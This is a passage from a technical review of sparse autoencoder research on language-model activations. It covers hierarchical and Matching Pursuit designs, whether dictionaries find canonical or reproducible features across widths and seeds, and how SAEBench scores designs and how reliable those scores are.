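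Cao and colleagues also used the tree to compare children of the same parent. They took activations on which a parent's children fire, reduced them to the two dimensions with the most variation, and drew the children's encoder directions in the same plane. In two of three published examples, each direction points towards the cluster of activations for its own child. In the third, one child's direction points the opposite way, which they attribute to the children firing on some of the same activations or to a plane that doesn't separate them. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly cover different cases.

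Parents and children with perfect coverage had nearly perpendicular decoder directions, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.044. Random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The same measurement in a TopK SAE gave 0.060, so parents and children can be nearly perpendicular without the tree too.

### A small SAE inside each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases the structure of its hierarchy on earlier work by two of the same researchers. That work found that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a component that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing components for all breeds lie in a small subspace associated with "dog".

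Their SAE has two levels. The top level is a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. Each top-level latent $j$ has a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only when latent $j$ is active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \Big( a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j\,\mathbf{x}) \Big)$$

The matrix $V_j$ compresses the activation to four or eight numbers, and $U_j$ maps the small SAE's output back to full size. Each small SAE fires only one sublatent, on the reasoning that a dog, for example, has only one breed. The loss includes the error of the top level alone, weighted a tenth as much as the full error, so that top-level latents mean something without their sublatents. Only 32 of the small SAEs run on any token, so they add very little computation.

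The researchers trained this design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia text in many languages. It reconstructed activations much better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. Some of that gain comes from a less sparse code, since each of the 32 active latents adds a sublatent. Absorption on the first-letter test was lower and rose more slowly with width.

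Muchane and colleagues also looked for duplicate latents that represent the same concept in different languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and listed the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. For each pair of languages, they then counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two lists. The count can run from 0, when the lists are identical, to 16, when they share no latents. For English and French, it averaged 8.4 with their SAE and 9.8 with the TopK SAE, and the other five language pairs showed similar differences.

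Neither test shows that the sublatents are special cases of their parents. Sublatents can't fire without their parents, so coverage isn't evidence of this, and the researchers rely on examples. A latent for question words has sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who", which form a clear hierarchy. A latent for marriage has a sublatent for divorce, and a latent for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford. Divorce isn't a kind of marriage and Stanford isn't a kind of Bay Area, so some sublatents are related to their parents by topic or location.

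Letting only one sublatent of a latent activate at a time also works badly for some concepts. The latent for airports has one sublatent for US airports and another for airport size, and a passage about the size of a US airport can activate only one of them.

### Linking separate dictionaries into a forest

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting, usually a nuisance, as evidence of the model's own hierarchy and try to record that hierarchy. They train four JumpReLU SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE reconstructs the activation on its own, using about 50 active latents. Every 5,000 steps, they assign each latent a parent, which is the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent, so the result is a set of separate trees and some unattached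 latents.

Two additions to the training pull parents and children together. The first is a loss that compares what a parent adds to its reconstruction with what all its children add to theirs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{p} = \Big\| a_p\,\mathbf{d}_p - \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{children}(p)} a_c\,\mathbf{d}_c \Big\|_2^2$$

It has a weight of only 0.01. The second is random swapping, which replaces the parent's output with the children's combined output at a rate of 5% while the smaller SAE reconstructs the activation.

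In the forest, a parent and its children are alternative descriptions of the same content at two levels of detail, so a latent for "dog" has to include whatever it shares with "animal". A Tree SAE instead adds the child's direction to the parent's, so the child needs to supply only the extra detail.

Nothing in the forest stops a child from firing without its parent, so coverage is a real test here. Luo and colleagues compared the forest with four independently trained SAEs that they linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. The table gives the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fires, averaged over all links:

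| Activations | Forest | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

Joint training helped in every case, as expected from a loss that penalizes disagreement between parents and children. Even so, about a quarter of child firings in Gemma and about two thirds in Qwen happened without the parent, so most links in the Qwen forest can't be strict parent–child relations. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the remaining mismatches and leave open whether the method causes them or some activations have no hierarchy.

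They also showed 5,000 randomly chosen linked pairs to another language model, Qwen3-Max, with passages on which each latent fires strongly. It judged pairs to have a valid parent–child relation more often in the forest than in the SAEs linked afterwards. This test is more independent of the training loss than the firing rates are, but the prompt didn't specify which latent should be broader, so a pair with the roles reversed would also count as valid. Using passages with strong firing also hides the cases where a parent fails to fire.

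Further experiments on layer 13 measured how far a parent's firing departed from the rule "active if any child is active". The forest had a mismatch of 21.3, compared with 36.1 for the SAEs linked afterwards. Removing the parent–child loss raised the forest's mismatch to 29.7, but removing the swapping raised it by only 0.9. Fixing the links early in training gave 24.2, and forcing every latent to have a parent gave 24.0.

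The forest's links barely reduced reconstruction quality. At 16,384 latents, the forest explained 71.0% of the variance, compared with 71.2% for the independent SAE. Its absorption score was 0.08, half the independent SAE's 0.16.

All these designs assume that latents roughly match the model's features. Plascencia points out that a hierarchical design has little to organise when they don't, as in the toy SAEs that reconstructed well but matched almost no features. It is an open question whether the hierarchical designs would do better on that data.

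### Picking latents one at a time

Matching Pursuit SAEs change the encoder instead of adding links. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once against the original activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm that picks one latent, subtracts its contribution and scores every latent again on what is left. Starting from the remainder $\mathbf{r}_0 = \mathbf{x}$, each step is

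$$j_t = \arg\max_i\; \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_t \qquad\qquad \mathbf{r}_{t+1} = \mathbf{r}_t - (\mathbf{d}_{j_t} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_{j_t}$$

The activation of the chosen latent is $\mathbf{d}_{j_t} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t$. If the algorithm picks a latent twice, its activation is the sum of the two values. There is no separate encoder matrix.

Suppose a dictionary has latents for "animal", "dog" and "wolf". The "dog" and "wolf" latents have similar directions, and both are perpendicular to "animal". The activation for a dog is $\mathbf{x} = (2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$.

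| Latent | Direction | Score in step 1 | Score in step 2 | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0) | **2.0** | 0 | 0 |
| dog | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | **1.5** | 0 |
| wolf | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Step 1 picks "animal" and leaves a residual of $(0,\ 1.5,\ 0)$. Step 2 picks "dog" and leaves a residual of zero, so the score for "wolf" drops from 1.2 to 0. An encoder that scored all three features at once along the same directions would also activate "wolf" on this dog example, unless its threshold were above 1.2. With a threshold that high, it would miss inputs where "wolf" is only weakly present.

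This should suit hierarchies if, as Costa and colleagues assume, features at different levels are perpendicular while features at the same level may overlap. They call this conditional orthogonality. Subtracting a latent's contribution leaves a remainder exactly perpendicular to it, so once "animal" has been subtracted, the next choice depends only on what distinguishes one animal from another. The remainder is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest pick, since a later subtraction can bring back a little of an earlier direction. In practice, Costa and colleagues found that remainders stayed nearly perpendicular to all the earlier picks.

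The algorithm picks the strongest latent first, which may not be the broadest. It also doesn't discourage absorption. If the dictionary above had a latent along $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$, which combines "animal" and "dog" in the same proportions as this activation, that latent would score 2.5 and explain the whole activation in one step.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on 20 synthetic features, three of which had three children each, and varied how much features at the same level overlapped. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features didn't have. The Matching Pursuit SAE recovered every feature when the correlation between siblings was 0 or 0.3. It recovered them only partly at 0.6 and failed to match the siblings' overlap at 0.9.

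This setting favoured the Matching Pursuit SAE. The data had 20 features in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The other SAEs had to average 1.36 active latents, the true number of active features, while the Matching Pursuit SAE could keep adding latents until almost none of the input was left to reconstruct. It was therefore under less of the sparsity pressure that causes absorption.

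On activations from four image models, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance than other designs at the same number of active latents. Their dictionaries overlapped more as a whole, but the latents selected for any one input overlapped less, as the theory predicts. The true features of those activations are unknown, so better reconstruction could mean better features or just a more flexible encoder.

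### What happens when features overlap more

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could separate those two explanations because SynthSAEBench has known features. They kept its 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. Having fewer dimensions forces the features closer together. In the standard benchmark, which has 768 dimensions, a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. This average is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so the test covered average similarities from about 0.11 to 0.26. All SAEs had an L0 of 25.

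More overlap makes the features harder to tell apart. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, while every other design explained less. But the Matching Pursuit latents also matched the true features less well and detected them less accurately, so the better reconstruction didn't come from finding those features.

The likely reason is the same step-by-step search that helped with the dog and the wolf. After the first few picks, the remainder is a blend of small contributions from many features. Among 4,096 latents, one will usually resemble that blend by chance, and picking it lowers the error even if its concept is absent. Greater overlap makes these chance matches closer. An ordinary encoder computes each latent's score with one fixed linear formula, so it is much less able to exploit these matches. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this may be why simple encoders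 have been so hard to beat.

The benchmark's features start as random directions, so a parent overlaps with its children about as much as with any other feature, which is not the geometry that Costa and colleagues assume. Its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as features, and they always take a fixed number of steps. Matching Pursuit might do better on a version with perpendicular levels. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, with up to six levels instead of three, Matching Pursuit SAEs still had the best reconstruction but poor latents.

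Cao and colleagues got a similar result in GPT-2 Small without any assumption about geometry. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than the Tree, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, but had clearly more splitting and absorption than even the plain TopK SAE. Automated descriptions also fitted the Matching Pursuit latents less well as L0 rose.

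## Is there one right level of detail?

With nested and tree-shaped dictionaries, researchers still have to choose how many latents to train and where one level ends and the next begins. These choices would matter less if every sufficiently large dictionary contained the same basic units, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured for dictionaries of unlimited size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say this would require a unique and complete set of atomic units, meaning units that don't break down into smaller ones. They call such units canonical and argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't find them.

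### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. They compared SAEs of different sizes by stitching, which means adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. The error rises when the smaller SAE already had that content, because the stitched SAE then adds it twice.

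Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so the researchers sort latents by a shortcut. For each latent $i$ in the larger SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one:

$$s_i = \max_j\, \cos\big(\mathbf{d}^{\text{large}}_i,\ \mathbf{d}^{\text{small}}_j\big)$$

A latent with $s_i$ below 0.7 counts as novel. The rest are "reconstruction latents", which mostly repeat what the smaller SAE already represents, so the researchers use them to replace their counterparts in that SAE instead of adding them. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, since adding latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error in GPT-2, but the threshold was closer to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

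In their summary, Bussmann and colleagues say that one third of latents are novel when the dictionary doubles in size. When it grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of them (43%) were novel. Two SAEs of the same size matched on 94% of their latents, so retraining alone would make only about 6% look new. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latent in the smaller SAE has a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher where this latent fires than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

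Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The full SAE with 1,536 latents has an error about 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so roughly half of the improvement comes from new content. The rest comes from swapping in latents that represent old content differently, which also lowered the average number of active latents.

Leask and colleagues repeated these steps with SAEs of up to 12,288 latents, and each larger SAE still had content that the previous one lacked. This shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but it doesn't rule out a complete dictionary at some much larger size. The more serious objection is that as dictionaries grow and gain content, their latents become less atomic.

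### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests composition. To check, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. It approximates each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as a sum of a few meta-latents:

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_m c_{im}\,\mathbf{u}_m$$

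Here $\mathbf{u}_m$ is the direction of a meta-latent, and most of the weights $c_{im}$ are zero. The researchers used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE and a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents. About four meta-latents were active per direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E. To test such decompositions, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

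The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents share a lot of structure. But 45% remains unexplained, and some of that may be what makes the Einstein latent specific to Einstein, since "German", "scientist" and "famous" also fit Max Planck. The language model could have a separate feature for Einstein as well as the broader ones, in which case the SAE has merged features that the model already had, including the narrow one.

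The meta-latents also closely resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents in a wide dictionary are therefore largely combinations of latents from a narrow one. This doesn't show which dictionary is closer to the model's own features.

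Bussmann and colleagues applied the same test to nested dictionaries. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the SAE it decomposed, again with about four active. At 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK directions but 42% in Matryoshka directions. The BatchTopK figure rose with width, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly the same.

We would expect this gap if nesting reduces absorption and composition. Latents that have absorbed the same broad concept all contain its direction, and a meta-SAE can pick out that shared direction.

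A score of 42% still leaves a lot of shared structure, so the test doesn't show that Matryoshka latents are atomic. Zero isn't necessarily the right target either, because related concepts may have similar directions in the model, and the test can't distinguish this similarity from a fault in the dictionary.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses the diagnosis in training. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, which is penalized for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily. On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised a score for automated descriptions by 7.6%, but increased squared error by 9.3%. The strongest penalty made the correlations worse. On Gemma 2 9B, the description score also improved, but the SAEs were not fully trained and the effect on correlations was small and mixed.

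Levinson's examples show how hard it is to define "atomic". An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The original latent scored 0.73 for its description, and the two new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17. The new latents do capture different meanings of "too", but by this measure neither was easier to describe than the original.

### Training the same dictionary twice

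Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can retrain an SAE with different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with TopK SAEs on one component of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm pairs them one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only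 30%.

Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. One training run can therefore miss concepts that another finds.

Overlap fell with greater width or $k$ and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier results were more reassuring. The 94% match that Leask and colleagues found came from smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that its training was robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds.

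Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that inconsistency is a fault researchers can measure and reduce. Their score is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $h$ latents each:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} \big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\ \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents on Pythia-160M. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents matched, since the average would be the same if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45. The SAEs were half as wide as those of Paulo and Belrose, which should raise the score, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement.

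Agreement was higher for latents that fire more often, averaging 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. Latents for broad concepts tend to fire often, so they should be among the more reproducible, although Song and colleagues didn't test this directly.

They also cite a uniqueness theorem. If every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ dictionary directions, and no two such sums coincide, then some set of $k\binom{h}{k}^2$ examples is enough to determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. With 16 latents and $k = 3$, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 in their synthetic test of that size, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the number exceeds the size of any possible dataset, and real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly. The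 theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible in principle, but it can't explain the score of 0.80.

Another synthetic test shows that disagreement between runs doesn't prove that there are no true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The dictionaries contained nearly all the right directions, but their spare latents differed. With 80 latents for 800 features, which is probably closer to language models, similarity dropped to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

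### What the unstable latents contain

In the largest study of this kind, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95%, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

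The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. Switching off a set of them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off a quarter as many stable latents. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable latents fire less often. The two groups also differed in the kinds of concept they represented: "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

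Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, compared with about a quarter of the time for those in the plane. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, so each run learns a different set. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

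They also compared designs on the same layer, each with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

This ranking conflicts with that of Song and colleagues, who found the most agreement in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. This may be partly because their L1 SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, which lower the average agreement over the whole dictionary.

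High agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. Absorption lowers the loss under an L1 penalty, so it should reappear in every run. Song and colleagues suggest choosing the $k$ that gives the most agreement, because in their synthetic data agreement fell when $k$ was too low or too high. In GPT-2, however, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80, so this rule would favour the sparsest SAE, which could be sparse enough to mix correlated features.

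Longer training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference's. They also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same dictionary if several conditions hold, one of which is that every lowest-loss solution contains the same features. If different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, more data doesn't determine which one the SAE learns.

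### Distilling a reusable core

Another approach is to carry the most useful latents over from one training run to the next. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling reserve a small set of latents, the core, that takes part in every nested reconstruction. They start from a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, select an initial core from it, and then repeat a cycle:

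1. Train a Matryoshka SAE with the current core. The core latents don't count towards the sparsity budget.
2. Score every latent in the core and in the first nested group by its influence on next-token prediction.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy the encoder directions of that set into a new SAE and freeze them. Everything else starts again from random values.

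The score multiplies a latent's activation $a_j$ by the slope of the model's prediction loss along the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1:

$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\Big(\big|\,a_j\;\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\,\big|\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector, and $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over tokens. A latent therefore scores highly if it sometimes matters a lot, even if it is usually inactive.

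After seven cycles with 65,536 latents, 197 latents (0.3% of the dictionary) had been selected in both of the last two cycles. To check this distilled core, the researchers trained another SAE with 197 random frozen directions. That SAE almost stopped using the random directions, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using the core.

The control shows that the core is useful, but not that runs discover it independently. Each new SAE receives the frozen encoder directions from the last one, so a latent persists by being selected again. The core also doesn't show that the other 99.7% of the dictionary is dispensable. Only latents in the existing core and the first nested group could be selected, which excluded narrow latents in later groups. Sparsity also affected how many latents carried over. In shorter trials, few survived at a $k$ of 20 to 80 and many did at 160 and 320, while training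 collapsed at 640.

New SAEs built around the core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and were better at changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others. Automated descriptions became much worse at the lowest $k$. Because the core does not count toward the budget, it can add up to 197 active latents, which is a lot when $k$ is 20, but a version that counted the core toward the budget showed similar trends. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found considerable noise in this benchmark suite, so small gains deserve some caution.

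### A choice of purpose or a problem of training?

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the width that suits their task. In their tests of how well a single latent predicts a known concept, the best width differed across eight datasets. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, without claiming that it lists the model's own features. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), advises researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features" and to report how stable they are across seeds.

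Bussmann and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. A simple change to the loss removed most of the absorption they measured, so they blame the training objective for faults that others had taken as limits of the method. Song and colleagues argue similarly about consistency, noting that TopK SAEs reached 0.80 without any mechanism to align different runs.

Comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds can't by itself settle which level of detail is right, because it only tests whether the same training choices produce the same dictionary. Even if every SAE with 768 latents learned one dictionary and every SAE with 49,152 latents learned another, the two dictionaries would still describe the model at different levels of detail. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as description length or the effect of each latent on the model's behaviour.

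The choice of features isn't arbitrary just because they exist at several levels of detail. If the model has separate directions for "animal" and "dog", a complete dictionary needs both. The right set of features would then span several levels, and nested dictionaries are meant to find that set. The choice is most plausibly a matter of convention where features share a small subspace and the activations don't determine their individual directions.

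Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more reproducible dictionary that explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The method requires several training runs, however, and researchers still have to choose the dictionary's width.

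## Which variants do better, and can the scores be trusted?

Reconstruction error can't show which SAE design is better, because a dictionary of mixed directions can reconstruct activations more accurately than the correct dictionary. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., ICML 2025) gives each SAE eight scores, and many later claims about SAE designs rely on them. In May 2026, SAEBench co-author David Chanin published an audit recommending that researchers stop using two of the eight, the same two on which Matryoshka SAEs had their clearest published leads.

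### How SAEBench computes its scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The seven designs were L1, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-anneal. The penalty in P-anneal SAEs moves during training from the L1 norm towards a count of active latents. They trained each design at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with target L0s from 20 to 640. All these SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

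Two of the eight scores are first-letter absorption and unlearning. The unlearning score measures how much Gemma-2-2B's answers on dangerous biology worsen when researchers push biology-related latents to negative values, provided that its answers on unrelated subjects hardly change. This score relies on only one of the existing unlearning test sets because Gemma-2-2B lacked the knowledge needed for the others.

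Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero, the score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Setting a whole layer to zero ruins the model's predictions, so the denominator is large and even mediocre SAEs score close to 1.

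Sparse probing tests whether single latents match concepts that people have labelled. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as telling whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French. For each task, the benchmark averages each latent's activation over each text, picks the latent whose average differs most between the two classes, and trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. Other versions use two or five latents. A classifier trained on a single entry of Gemma's activation vector instead of a latent has an accuracy of 0.65.

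Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the cue-removal test that Bussmann and colleagues used in their ablations. It starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can use gender to guess the profession. The benchmark then finds the latents most important for predicting gender, sets them to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of texts:

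$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy, and the oracle is a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the oracle reaches 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43. A high score suggests the dictionary keeps gender and profession in separate latents.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions. The benchmark trains one classifier per class, zeroes the latents most relevant to class $i$, and records the drop in accuracy $D_{ij}$ of the classifier for class $j$:

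$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{ij}$$

If the targeted classifiers lose 10 percentage points on average and the others lose 2, the score is 0.08. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the benchmark removes. Karvonen and colleagues computed them with 5 to 500 latents removed and based their main results on 20, few enough that a person could still inspect them by hand.

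In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent and then predicts which of 14 other sequences activate it. Ten of the sequences are random, and four come from texts that activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. Most latents don't activate on most random text, so always predicting "no activation" would score about 10/14, or 0.71.

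RAVEL, a test that SAEBench adopted from earlier work, checks whether latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the benchmark encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", uses a trained mask to select latents, copies their values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and has the model complete prompts. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The final score averages the rate of successful changes (cause) and the rate at which other facts survive (isolation). A supervised method that learned its own directions for the task scored 0.87.

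### How the designs rank

Among the Gemma SAEs with about 65,000 latents, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered at L0s below 100, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and L1. At L0s between 100 and 500, most of the differences were small, and only the P-anneal and L1 SAEs still did clearly worse.

This order predicts little about the other scores. In the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight scores: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Their lead on SCR and absorption was roughly 30–40%. Bussmann and colleagues had reported the same leads on SCR and TPP. The two studies share tests, baseline SAEs and two authors, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

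L1 SAEs did worse than the other designs on five of the eight scores. Surprisingly, though, L1 SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 beat every other SAE at predicting labelled concepts from a single latent.

Loss recovered and automated interpretability rose with width in every design. SCR generally rose with width in Matryoshka SAEs but fell in most of the others. Absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspected at first that the SCR result was an artefact, because zeroing 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary. They repeated the comparison while removing from 5 to 500 latents, and most of the flat designs still got worse with width. L1 SAEs improved, but they started with the lowest scores. In the first Gemma Scope, which has flat dictionaries of up to a million latents, absorption, SCR and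 TPP also got worse with width.

These results fit Karvonen and colleagues' hypothesis that splitting and absorption damage broad latents as a flat dictionary grows. Their data don't test this hypothesis directly.

No single L0 suited every score:

| Score | Where it was best |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | low L0 |
| Sparse probing, SCR | moderate L0 |
| Loss recovered, absorption | high L0 |
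| TPP, RAVEL | L0 above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. The best range for TPP and RAVEL surprised them, and they suggest that allowing fewer active latents forces the SAE to combine several concepts in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated 200 to 250 for the same layer. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead above 200, so if this estimate is right, nesting helps most in dictionaries that are too sparse.

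Nesting's lead on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that nesting helps on SCR comes from only one layer of one model.

### Noise between reruns

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores comes from the benchmark. The table gives results for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be statistically reliable at the 95% level.

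| Score | Mean | Spread relative to mean | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, original version, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
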